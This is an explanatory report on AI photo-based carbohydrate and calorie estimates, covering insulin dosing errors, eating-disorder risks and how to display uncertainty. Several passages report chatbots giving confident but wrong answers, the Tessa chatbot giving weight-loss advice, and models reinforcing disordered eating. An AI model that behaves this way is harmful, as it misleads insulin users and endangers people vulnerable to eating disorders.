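Automated insulin delivery systems can compensate for underestimated carbohydrate more easily than for overestimated carbohydrate. These systems supply a steady background of insulin and adjust it every few minutes. If the user enters too little carbohydrate, the system detects the rising glucose and delivers more insulin. When the entry is too high, the system delivers all the excess insulin at the start of the meal and can then only reduce or stop the background supply.

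The background insulin supply is small compared with a large dosing error. Adults in one trial described below used about 24 units of background insulin a day, or 1 unit an hour. Even if a pump stopped delivery completely, it would need three hours to hold back the 3 extra units in the example above, and by then much of the excess would have acted. In *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues (2020) tell clinicians that these systems correct some high glucose after meals but cannot make up for excessive doses given for overestimated carbohydrate. They based this on clinical and research experience and did not measure the effect.

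If a photo estimate is 20 g too low, 20 g of carbohydrate goes unannounced, and an automated insulin delivery system would probably compensate for it. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* (Talbo, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one such system, the MiniMed 780G. Time in range was 70.8% when users left up to 20 g unannounced and 70.3% when they announced it. With 40 g or more unannounced, time above range was 15 to 20% higher. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people using one of two systems ate breakfasts containing 30 g of carbohydrate. Four hours later, the change in glucose did not differ significantly between announced and unannounced meals.

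Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, tested the effect of deliberately overestimating carbohydrate. Twenty adults ate the same breakfast twice, once with an insulin dose for slightly less carbohydrate than it contained and once with a dose for 20 g too much. The breakfast contained 75 g of carbohydrate for ten of them and 45 g for the other ten. The overestimate did not significantly increase time with glucose below 4 mmol/L in either group. But three episodes of hypoglycaemia occurred, all between three and four hours after a breakfast with the overestimated dose.

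Three episodes in 20 people is a lower rate than the one in three among children after a 20 g overestimate without automation. However, the system had two protections that most people lack. It could deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and it capped any meal dose at 21% of the day's insulin. The cap reduced the overestimated dose for seven of the ten people who ate the larger breakfast, and removed the error entirely for three of them. Nobody who ate the smaller breakfast reached the cap, and two of those ten had hypoglycaemia. Many participants also started with high glucose, so it could fall further before becoming too low.

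Trials of simplified meal announcement have tested whether users need to count carbohydrates at all. Laesser and colleagues had 43 young people use the CamAPS FX system for three months with carbohydrate counting and three months with four buttons labelled snack, small, medium and large. They set the medium meal to each person's usual carbohydrate intake, and the snack, small and large meals to 25%, 50% and 150% of it. Time in range was 69.9% with the buttons and 70.7% with counting. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to +1.1 percentage points, well inside the preset 5-point margin. Time below 3.9 mmol/L was about 2% with both methods.

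These were the same young people whose estimates had been off by 23.4 g in the picture quiz. The trial therefore compared rough meal sizes with poor counting, and provides little evidence about how they compare with accurate counting. In a trial with the MiniMed 780G, adolescents who counted did do better, with 80.3% time in range compared with 73.5% for those who chose from three fixed amounts (*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*). Users of another system, the iLet, don't enter grams, only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. In a trial with 219 people, time in range rose from 51% to 65% with the iLet. But the comparison group used other kinds of treatment, so the gain may be due more to automation than to the simpler meal announcement.

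*Fully closed-loop systems* describes a small camp study in which 16 adolescents used an open-source closed-loop system. They spent three days entering carbohydrate in grams, three days entering rough meal sizes and three days not announcing meals. Time in range was about 80 to 83% under all three conditions. Glucose was below 3.0 mmol/L for 1.05% of the time with gram counts and practically never under the other two conditions, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Users who enter gram counts may enter one that is too high.

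For someone with a modern pump, a photo estimate may only need to distinguish a small meal from a large one. If a person's medium meal is 56 g, the neighbouring sizes are 28 and 84 g, so they would still choose the right size with an error of up to 14 g on a typical medium meal. People who inject insulin do not have this margin for error. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites studies that link inaccurate estimates to both high and low glucose, even in people who use automated insulin delivery.

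### Warnings, safeguards and injuries

In January 2026, the UK's Diabetes Technology Network accepted general chatbots as a supplement for making a first carbohydrate estimate from a photograph or spotting patterns in glucose data, but not as a source of insulin doses. Street, in *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, warns that chatbots can misread food and give widely different estimates for it. He says they also tend to fill in missing information to keep a conversation going, which produces wrong answers that "appear confident and correct". The network asks clinicians to teach patients to check AI output against reliable data, supply details such as the weight of the food, and carefully review any suggested change to insulin.

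Tim Street also ran Diabettech's repeated-query experiment, so the statement and the experiment are not independent. He sits on the network's committee as an "expert by experience", meaning a patient rather than a clinician. The tests in which extra information reduced the error separately support his advice about weights. The advice to check the answer is harder to follow, because patients must already be able to count carbohydrates well enough to notice a mistake.

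Developers of systems that calculate an insulin dose from a photograph rely on the same kind of check. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* (Velombe, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises 40 foods, uses a general AI model to estimate the portion size, looks up the carbohydrate and divides it by the patient's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. The user has to confirm or correct the food and the portion before the system displays any insulin advice. Displaying that advice would probably make it a medical device. The average portion error was 12.3 g. If those are grams of cooked rice, the error is only about 3.4 g of carbohydrate, or a third of a unit of insulin at a ratio of 1:10. Confirmation should catch a wrong food name, but it is less likely to catch a wrong weight, because users who need the estimate probably can't judge 180 g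 of rice by eye.

None of these studies documents an injury from an AI carbohydrate estimate. The danger is inferred from two findings together. Errors of 20 g or more are common, and in a controlled test a 20 g overestimate caused hypoglycaemia in a third of the children. The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety, because in most of the accuracy studies nobody took insulin based on the estimates. People did in the GoCARB trial, but it amounted to only 20 person-weeks of use. It is also hard to trace an overnight drop in glucose to the estimate rather than to exercise that evening, alcohol or the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, since the record may show only the grams entered into the pump.

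## Calorie figures and eating disorders

A more accurate carbohydrate figure makes treatment safer for a person with diabetes, but accuracy does less to protect a person with an eating disorder. Counting calories is a common symptom of these illnesses, and even a tracker that gave accurate figures for every meal could make it worse.

### Three sources of harm

Tracking can do harm by keeping a person's attention on numbers and giving them a limit to stay under. A wrong figure can do harm if the person eats more or less because of it. A figure that looks exact can do harm if the person follows "612 kcal" more rigidly than they would follow a rough estimate. Each possibility needs its own test:

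| Source of harm | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Tracking | People who track and similar people who do not |
| A wrong figure | Correct and incorrect figures in the same app |
| A figure that looks exact | The same estimate shown as one number and as a range |

Nearly all the research compares people who track with people who don't. The main review, *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025), covers 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Moody and colleagues do not describe any of the studies as a test of photo estimates. Their evidence comes from ordinary calorie-tracking apps and activity trackers such as Fitbit, so any conclusion about AI photo apps is an extrapolation.

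### What patients and other users report

In *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders*, Levinson and colleagues (2017) asked 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder about MyFitnessPal. About 75% had used it, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. Moody and colleagues give 83% rather than 73% for the same study, and add that 30% of users thought the app had contributed "very much". Users who blamed the app tended to have stronger symptoms, but the correlation with dietary restraint, the effort to limit eating, was only 0.25.

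The survey cannot separate the three harms. A patient who says the app contributed may mean that they felt compelled to log every meal, that a figure misled them, or that they trusted the figures too much.

For *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) surveyed and interviewed 24 young women with eating disorder symptoms and had them do a think-aloud exercise. The women said the apps triggered or worsened their symptoms by focusing heavily on numbers, encouraging overuse and giving certain kinds of feedback. According to Moody and colleagues, some of Eikey's participants found the apps' warnings about very low intake motivating, the opposite of what the developers intended. In an earlier interview study of 16 people with eating disorders who used MyFitnessPal, more than half felt obsessed with logging.

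Fixation on numbers was one of Eikey's eight themes, and it is the closest this research comes to evidence about figures that look exact. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* (2025), which covers 15 studies of adults outside clinics, also discusses the reification of data, or treating a number as if it were the thing it measures. But neither paper shows that a rounded figure or a range would have made users less fixated. Other app features could also do harm. ABC News' *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (2026) points to the risks of gaming features, such as trophies, for some users.

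Surveys outside clinics link tracking to disordered eating, which includes harmful eating behaviour and attitudes that may not amount to an illness. Eight cross-sectional studies (surveys at a single point in time) measured overall disordered eating, and seven found more of it among tracker users. The exception was a study of 72 student athletes.

The largest survey of calorie trackers in the review, by Messer and colleagues (2021), had 1,357 participants. People who had used a calorie-tracking app scored 0.94 standard deviations higher for disordered eating than people who had not. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average user scored higher than about 83% of non-users. Most gaps in the review were smaller. Users and non-users did not differ in how often they binged. Among users, those who tracked for weight and shape scored much higher for disordered eating than those who tracked for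 health.

### Follow-up studies and trials

Studies that follow people over time can show whether tracking comes before the symptoms. Hahn and colleagues surveyed 1,446 young Americans in 2010 and 2018, and those who used diet or activity apps as adolescents had more disordered eating as young adults. The researchers surveyed 138 of the participants again in 2022 and found that the type of app made no difference. Disordered eating increased among those who used apps to manage their weight, but not among those who used them for healthy eating or exercise.

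Berry and colleagues (2024) looked at much shorter periods. They had 68 undergraduate women use MyFitnessPal for eight weeks, with no comparison group. When a woman tracked more at one point in the day, she reported more dietary restraint at the next point, but not on the following day. Women who tracked more often over the whole study did not report more restraint on average.

Random assignment gives the best evidence about cause. Moody and colleagues found three randomised trials:

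| Trial | Participants | Assigned to | Compared with people not assigned a tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues (2021) | 192 undergraduate women in the US | MyFitnessPal for one month | No difference in disordered eating |
| Jospe and colleagues (2018) | 250 adults in a New Zealand weight-loss programme | MyFitnessPal for 15 weeks spread over a year | No difference in disordered eating at 12 months |
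| Gittus and colleagues (2020) | 262 undergraduate women in Australia | A Fitbit for ten days | Less dietary restraint and binge eating |

The trial by Hahn and colleagues is the most relevant. According to its registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Tracking Our Lives Study*, cross-sectional studies had linked tracking to eating disorder risk in students but could not establish cause. Moody and colleagues judged the trial the only controlled study with enough participants to detect a difference between groups. Jospe and colleagues lost more than 20% of their participants, and many of the rest did not follow the instructions. The Fitbit trial had inadequate randomisation and did not test a calorie counter.

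Even the trial by Hahn and colleagues does not rule out uncommon harms. In the MyFitnessPal group, the odds of binge eating were 1.51 times as high and the odds of fasting were 0.47 times as high. Neither difference was statistically significant, which suggests that few women reported these behaviours and that the estimates are imprecise. No participant reported purging, but if half of the 192 women used the app, zero cases among 96 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3% in a month (1 − 0.05^(1/96) = 0.031).

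### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who took part. According to *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which used data from the same trial, Hahn and colleagues excluded women who had ever had an eating disorder diagnosis, whose symptom scores indicated high risk, or who had tracked their diet in the past year. These rules protected the participants and made the comparison cleaner, but they excluded the people most likely to be harmed and most likely to choose a tracker themselves.

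Trials that exclude people vulnerable to eating disorders can miss the harm from calorie tracking, and clinic surveys leave out everyone who tracked and stayed well. For example, tracking might make 10 of 1,000 people ill, all of them among the 50 who were already vulnerable, and affect nobody else. A trial that excluded the 50 would correctly find no effect, while the 10 would correctly tell their clinic that the app contributed. Neither result is enough to estimate how common the harm is in the whole population.

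Cross-sectional surveys can also mistake an effect of disordered eating for its cause. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 100 have disordered eating, and an app that has no effect on anyone. If 60% of those 100 use the app because they already want to count calories, but only 30% of the others do, the survey will show:

| | With disordered eating | Without | Share with disordered eating |
|---|---|---|---|
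| App users | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Non-users | 40 | 630 | 6% |

Users could be three times as likely to have disordered eating even if the app had no effect, because people who already have disordered eating may be more likely to choose it. There is some evidence for this. In a Canadian study of 676 people by O'Loughlin and colleagues (2023), those with an eating disorder diagnosis had 3.3 times the odds of having tracked their food in the past year. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but the odds of activity tracking were about five times as high. Worried people could also choose trackers that then add to their worry.

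Reliance on memory is another weakness, mainly of the clinic survey. Patients judged an app's role in an illness they already had, and people who are ill tend to look for causes. Patients may also be more likely to blame an app if they have heard clinicians criticise calorie apps, or to defend it if they are attached to it.

The studies also covered very different lengths of time. Participants asked to track for a month stop when the study ends, but people who choose to track may continue for years. In the survey by Messer and colleagues, longer use was associated with higher disordered eating scores. The correlation was only 0.18, though, and people with stronger symptoms may keep tracking for longer.

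Together, the studies suggest that a month of calorie tracking is unlikely to cause widespread disordered eating in young women at low risk. They provide much less evidence about long-term use by people who have an eating disorder or are close to developing one. For that group, the best evidence is patients' own accounts, which justify caution but cannot show how much illness the apps cause.

### What photo estimates add

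Many people with eating disorders already count calories in their heads. Moody and colleagues suggest that trackers may encourage this by reducing the mental effort of counting. Photographing a meal reduces the effort further, because the user no longer has to search for each food or judge its weight. That could help someone who would otherwise spend the evening calculating, but it could equally lead the same person to count meals they would otherwise not have counted.

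Photo apps also give calorie figures for meals that have no barcode, such as a friend's curry or a restaurant dish. These meals were previously hard to count, so someone trying to stop counting could eat them without a figure. Mixed dishes with hidden oil are also among the foods that the apps estimate worst.

A photograph is also easy to submit again, and a user who is afraid of eating too much may believe the highest answer. This habit leads to a consistent overestimate even if the model's answers are correct on average. If repeated answers have a coefficient of variation of 10%, the higher of two will be about 6% above the true value on average, and the highest of five about 12%.

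None of the tracking studies above tested these effects. A trial could compare photo logging with manual logging, but it would also need to measure how often people checked and how they felt about uncounted meals. Total use would not show whether people found logging a relief or felt compelled to do it.

### Chatbots that discuss the result

A calorie app usually stops at the figure. A chatbot can go on to comment on the meal, suggest a smaller one or answer a worried follow-up question. Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, studied the risks of such conversations for people vulnerable to eating disorders. Amy Winecoff works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, and Kevin Klyman at Stanford University. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates and sorted the risks into seven categories:

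- generalised diet and health advice
- encouragement of disordered behaviour
- help with hiding symptoms
- "thinspiration", meaning content that glorifies thinness or weight loss
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself
- excessive focus on the body
- narrow or stereotyped views of who has an eating disorder

The first category includes calorie estimates for foods. These may be harmless or useful to most people, but the chatbot has no information about who is asking. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist, told the researchers that an answer might be right for the general population but "just wrong for this population".

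The interviews also support the concern about figures that look exact. Winecoff and Klyman note that AI systems often give confident but incorrect answers. Cheri Levinson, who led the 2017 survey of patients, said that people with eating disorders often think in black and white, which makes it hard for them to question advice that sounds authoritative. Another expert said that people with anorexia may treat information about a "normal" diet as rules. Disclaimers may not solve this, because patients may not interpret them as the developer intended.

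These are the judgements of experts, whom the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. The researchers did not interview people for their lived experience of an eating disorder, partly because discussing harmful AI conversations might have upset them. They also did not measure how often chatbots behave in these ways. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *November U.S. Newsletter* (2025) reports that some public AI systems "display risky behaviors", but the paper supports this with selected examples.

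A change of software can remove a safeguard, as happened with Tessa, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association. Tessa was designed to give only prewritten answers, but according to Winecoff and Klyman, the technology provider switched it to generative AI without the association's knowledge. Tessa began giving weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down in 2023.

Clinicians who advised on *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) said that adolescents and young adults with eating disorders sometimes use chatbots as an alternative source of guidance. Patients who see the disorder as part of who they are may avoid ordinary care and prefer a chatbot that does not challenge them. Education Week (2025) covered a report that found chatbots typically miss warning signs of eating disorders, although companies had improved responses to messages about suicide and self-harm.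 *Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinical review which found that some AI replies reinforced disordered behaviour or gave overgeneralised health advice.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, built a test from the seven categories. They put 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open models, Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6. Each model received every question on its own and with 16 short user biographies that varied race, gender and body size. About 70% of the biographies also stated that the user had an eating disorder or was otherwise vulnerable.

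Another AI model, Claude, graded each reply in each category, giving 0 points for high risk, 1 for medium and 2 for low. The safety score is the total as a percentage of the 14-point maximum. Moving from high to low risk in one category therefore raises the score by about 14 percentage points (2/14).

High-risk replies were about twice as common when the model saw only the question. Stating a vulnerability explicitly raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points, about as much as making one category safe would. Without a biography, the models did worst on general advice, which includes calorie estimates, and on encouraging disordered behaviour. Replies also differed by the user's race, gender and especially body size. Wang, Chu and colleagues think the models may rely on the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women, which would leave other users less protected.

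The test used single written questions, so it did not measure how the models respond in a long conversation or to a photograph. But the forum questions often contained slang that an informed reader would recognise as a warning sign, and the models often missed it. A picture of a plate with the request "How many calories?" offers even less evidence that the user is vulnerable. Refusing all such requests would not be a good solution, since most people who ask have ordinary reasons.

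### The direction of the error in recovery

No study described here measured what patients did after receiving a wrong calorie figure, but we can still work out the likely effects for particular situations.

A dietitian treating a patient for anorexia may set a meal plan to restore the patient's weight. If the patient uses an app that estimates calories from photographs, and serves food until the estimate matches the plan, an estimate that is 20% too high means the patient eats only about 83% of the planned calories (1/1.2). The app shows that the meal meets the plan, so neither the patient nor the dietitian has an obvious reason to look for the shortfall.

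If the app's estimates are 20% too low, a patient who uses them to meet a calorie target will eat 125% of the planned amount (1/0.8). For someone who needs to gain weight, this is usually less dangerous than an overestimate, although severely malnourished patients need medical supervision because eating much more too quickly can also be dangerous. The greater risk may be that a patient who accepted a meal because of the app's figure later learns that it left out the cooking oil and feels deceived. They may eat less at the next meal to compensate, or stop trusting the dietitian who allowed the app.

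Even an app whose errors average out to zero can reduce a patient's intake if the patient treats its figure as an upper limit. Suppose a patient receives the planned meal every day, and the app overestimates the calories by 20% on half of the days and underestimates them by 20% on the other half. When the figure is too high, the patient leaves food until it matches the plan, and so eats 83% of the meal. When it is too low, they eat the whole meal and add nothing. Their average intake is about 92% of the plan because they respond only to the overestimates.

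It is hard to predict whether calorie estimates for these patients will more often be too high or too low. The four apps in the NIH test underestimated the calories in the test meals, but general models that lean towards a typical portion are more likely to overestimate a small one. People who restrict their food often eat small portions, so a model that underestimates for most other users may overestimate for them.

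The person reading the figure may also be a parent. If the child has ARFID or anorexia, an overestimate can hide that the child has eaten too little. An underestimate can lead the parent to press the child to eat more after a sufficient meal, which may make the next meal harder. In bulimia, an overestimate after a binge could add to the patient's distress and strengthen the urge to compensate.

More accurate estimates would reduce all of these errors, but they would not help a patient whose main difficulty is having a calorie figure for every meal, and they might make that patient trust the figures more.

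### Tracking as part of treatment

Some treatments ask patients to record what they eat. Moody and colleagues cite food diaries in cognitive behavioural therapy for eating disorders and diet tracking in weight-management treatment for binge-eating disorder. Even without calorie counts, such a diary can help a patient and therapist see what happens before a binge or a missed meal. Consumer trackers, by contrast, give instant feedback, comparisons with other users and game-like rewards, and usually no therapist interprets the record.

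Apps made for treatment can record emotions and thoughts alongside meals. In *Comparing a Tailored Self-Help Mobile App With a Standard Self-Monitoring App*, Tregarthen, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial of one such app, Recovery Record. They compared a standard version based on cognitive behavioural therapy with one that adapted its content to the user's symptoms. Both groups monitored themselves, so the trial cannot show whether monitoring itself helps.

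*Sustained Effects of Brief Electronic Self-monitoring as an Early Intervention* is a thesis on 90 women with eating and weight concerns. Half of them recorded their food for three weeks and half recorded their appetite. Binge eating and concerns about body shape fell by similar amounts in both groups. This is mildly reassuring about food records for women at some risk, but without an unmonitored group it is impossible to say how many would have improved anyway.

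Other studies suggest that what people record matters. In *A Smartphone App to Improve Intuitive Eating and Diet Quality*, 45 students used an app to record their hunger and fullness at each meal. After four weeks they ate more fruit, and their disordered eating had not increased. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes* also reports no increase in disordered eating in a 12-month trial of weight tracking with limited, unobtrusive reminders. It notes, however, that calorie tracking may have different effects. Neither result shows that a calorie counter is safe for a patient.

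A photograph with the calorie figure hidden could serve as a diary entry, recording that a meal took place and roughly what it contained, with less writing for the patient. AI tools might also help people who are waiting for care. Winecoff and Klyman's experts pointed to the shortage of specialists and thought chatbots might help some users recognise early symptoms or consider seeking help before they were ready to tell anyone.

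Moody and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients how and why they use trackers. It would also be worth asking patients who use photo apps which meals they photograph, whether they ask for the same estimate again, and what they do when the calorie figure is higher than they expected.

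## How uncertainty should be shown to users

An app that shows "612 kcal" could show a range instead, or a warning, or no number at all. The most careful experiments on these choices were done outside nutrition, on official statistics, bus times and medical questions. Researchers testing food apps have mostly studied how people correct estimates, not how they interpret them. Not all of the findings from other fields apply to food apps, because a person with diabetes may act on a figure within minutes, while someone reading the news has little at stake in it.

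### False precision on the bathroom scale

Digital scales, like calorie apps, show more digits than their users can make sense of. A blogger at Fit Is a Feminist Issue (2017) noted that body weight can change by 2 kg or more in a day, while some scales register changes of a tenth of a pound (about 45 g). Ordinary fluctuation can therefore be over 40 times the smallest step on the display. The blogger knew that the small changes were noise, but they could still make her "feel really bad".

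Kay, Morris and colleagues (2013), in *There's No Such Thing As Gaining a Pound*, studied how people interpret their weight readings, using product reviews, a journaling study of weight fluctuation, interviews with experts and a large survey of scale users. People's beliefs about their readings often didn't match what a scale can measure or what matters clinically. Those who understood weight fluctuation better also trusted their scales more.

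That last result probably won't carry over to food photographs. People who understand that body weight fluctuates have a reason to trust a scale whose readings change, because each reading can be right. The food on a plate stays the same, and a photo estimate that is 200 kcal off is wrong, so users who understand this should trust it less.

### Ranges and words in the news

Many organisations avoid publishing ranges because they expect to lose the public's trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that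 the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. The average ratings were:

| | Figure only | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without a significant loss of trust. The sentence reduced both perceived certainty and trust more than the range did. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. They also tested 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website, using an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made it seem slightly less certain and did not measurably change trust.

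These results should reassure a company that fears losing customers if it shows ranges, but they don't show that a range serves users better than a sentence does. If an estimate is poor, a display that lowers users' trust in it is working as intended.

Two other findings matter more for a food app. Calling a figure "estimated" or putting "around" in front of it did almost nothing to make readers see it as more uncertain. The width of the range also made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and readers rated the figure about equally uncertain. A food app's users might also find "55 to 65 g" and "30 to 120 g" about equally uncertain.

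The researchers suggest that readers could not tell whether a range was wide because few people know the normal error in unemployment figures. Someone who takes one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate can see that the dose varies by 1 unit across the first range and by 9 units across the second. Insulin users may therefore pay more attention to a range's width, but this has not been tested.

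### Dots for a late bus

Bus apps have a similar problem. They predict a single arrival time, and a passenger who trusts it too much can miss the bus. In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues designed a display for phone screens called a quantile dotplot. The software divides the possible arrival times into, say, 20 equally likely slices and draws one dot for each, so a passenger can work out a probability by counting dots, each of which stands for a 1 in 20 chance. Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example* explains that someone willing to miss 2 buses in 20 counts two dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time shown there.

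The researchers asked 541 people, most of them users of a real bus app, to judge probabilities from several displays. Estimates from a display of 20 dots varied less than those from a smooth curve, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points compared with 13. A display of 100 dots was no better than the curve, presumably because people don't want to count that many. People also found the 20 dots less attractive than the curve, and many doubted that they could use such displays while walking to a bus stop.

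Reading a probability correctly is only useful if it leads to a better decision. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested decisions in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Their 408 participants decided up to 40 times when to leave for a bus, and earned or lost money depending on the outcome. Each person saw either an arrival time with no uncertainty shown or one of nine displays of uncertainty.

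By the end, people shown a 50-dot display made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than people shown only the arrival time. Their choices were also more consistent. How well text worked depended on the probability it stated. A line giving the time at or after which the bus had a 99% or 60% chance of arriving worked nearly as well as 20 dots, but the same line at 85% was hardly better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues point out that a single threshold suits only some decisions, and that people may read 85% as near certainty. Some people shown a chart with plain interval bars also made poor choices.

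This is the best evidence that showing uncertainty can improve people's decisions, but estimating food differs from the bus experiment in two ways. The simulated buses arrived according to the same probabilities that the displays showed, so every display was perfectly calibrated, whereas a food app's calibration can't be guaranteed. The participants also learned the result after every choice, and those with the better displays improved with practice. Someone who eats a plate of rice never finds out how much carbohydrate it held, and their glucose three hours later gives only a rough clue.

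### Hedged answers from AI

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that answered only half correctly. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the phrase was impersonal, like "There is uncertainty, but". Participants could also follow links or search the internet.

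| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with "I'm not sure" | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

The first-person hedge significantly raised accuracy, but the impersonal one did not. The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, so they seem to have worked by making people check. People still accepted some wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and hedged in the first person, participants answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

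The participants could check against the internet, but a person looking at a friend's curry often has nothing to check against. A hedge may then only make them uneasy about a figure they will use anyway. Microsoft's design guidance recommends hedging phrases, but the company also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied what people infer when an AI gives reasons for its answer. Their 301 participants read answers from three older language models and judged how likely each answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence further without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for participants'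 judgements was about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). People judged the answers more accurately in these cases, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to find a better one. An app that writes a paragraph of reasoning about each food could therefore make its figure more convincing without making it easier to judge. Matching the wording to the model's confidence also requires a signal that tracks errors in grams, and the internal signals that worked for naming dishes have not been shown to do this.

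### Seven ways to show one plate

Suppose an app's central estimate for a plate is 60 g of carbohydrate, with a tested 90% range of 45 to 80 g. At one unit of insulin per 10 g, the centre corresponds to 6 units and the range to anything from 4.5 to 8. The app could show this in several ways:

| Display | What appears on the screen | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare figure | 60 g | Quick to read and easy to enter in a calculator | Hides the possibility of 45 or 80 g |
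| Rounded figure | About 60 g | Drops digits that mean nothing | Readers barely notice "about" |
| Range | 45 to 80 g, most likely 60 g | Shows that the dose could change by several units | Readers may ignore the width |
| Dots | 20 dots, one below 45 g and one above 80 g | Lets people count to whatever risk they accept | Unfamiliar and slower to read |
| Category | Medium meal | Claims little precision | Hides how close the meal is to "large" |
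| Question | How much rice is there? | Can narrow the range | Only helps if the user knows |
| Refusal | No estimate | Cannot mislead | Leaves the user to guess |

Rounding an estimate conveys less of its uncertainty than it seems to. Most people would take "about 60 g" to mean roughly 55 to 65 g, but the tested range is three and a half times as wide.

A category can be enough for a pump that asks only for the size of a meal. For someone whose medium meal is 56 g, a meal above 70 g is closer to large than to medium. The range of 45 to 80 g extends by the same ratio on both sides of the 60 g estimate, since 60 is a third more than 45 and 80 is a third more than 60. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits this range, the plate has about a 19% chance of being closer to a large meal. "Medium, possibly large" would convey this uncertainty better than "medium".

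If the app refuses to estimate a meal, the user still has to eat and take insulin, and must rely on their own estimate. In the records that Roversi and colleagues analysed, patients' estimates for meals of around 60 g of carbohydrate had errors with a standard deviation of 12 to 16 g. The app's range of 45 to 80 g for this plate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 g, so the patient's own estimate would probably be slightly less accurate. If the range were 20 to 140 g, most patients could estimate more accurately on their own, and the app should not offer a figure.

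### Asking the right question

Asking the user a question is the only option in the table that can improve the estimate. *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) separates uncertainty caused by an unclear request from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge or by unpredictability in the world. "How many carbs is this?" is unclear if two people are sharing the dish, and one question settles it. A question can also fill a gap in the model's knowledge, such as whether the yogurt is sweetened, if the user has seen the pot. It can't help with the amount of sugar in a restaurant's sauce, because the diner doesn't know that either.

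The best question depends on the figure the user needs. On the example plate from the first section, the rice has about 50 g of carbohydrate and the sauce about 10 g. Suppose the typical error is 10 g for the rice and 4 g for the sauce. If the errors are independent, they combine to √(10² + 4²) = 10.8 g, and a 90% range is about 35 g wide, or 3.5 units at 1:10. The effect of a perfect answer about each food would be:

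| What the user supplies | Remaining typical error (g) | Width of the 90% range (g) | Width in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Carbohydrate in the sauce | 10.0 | 33 | 3.3 |
| Carbohydrate in the rice | 4.0 | 13 | 1.3 |

The sauce has the larger percentage uncertainty (40% compared with 20%), but asking about it would barely narrow the total for the meal. For someone counting calories, the most useful question for the same plate might be about cooking oil. An app should therefore rank its questions by how much each answer would narrow the figure that matters to the user, rather than by the percentage uncertainty of each food.

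Users' answers also contain errors. People usually know which milk they poured, but not how many grams of rice they served. Asking "Did you weigh it?" or "How many of these spoons?" may get a better answer than "How many grams?"

Research on food apps that ask follow-up questions is only beginning. *SnappyMeal* (2025) tested one such app over a period of ordinary use. Most participants had not seen follow-up questions in a food log before, and they logged too irregularly for firm conclusions. *DietGlance* (2025) instead leaves it to users to correct a food, an amount or the percentage eaten in a table, and the software then recalculates the totals. Entering the percentage eaten is an easy way to account for leftovers.

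### Whether correction is too much work

People photograph food to save effort, and an app that asks questions about every photo saves them less. At three meals a day, one question per meal adds up to over a thousand a year.

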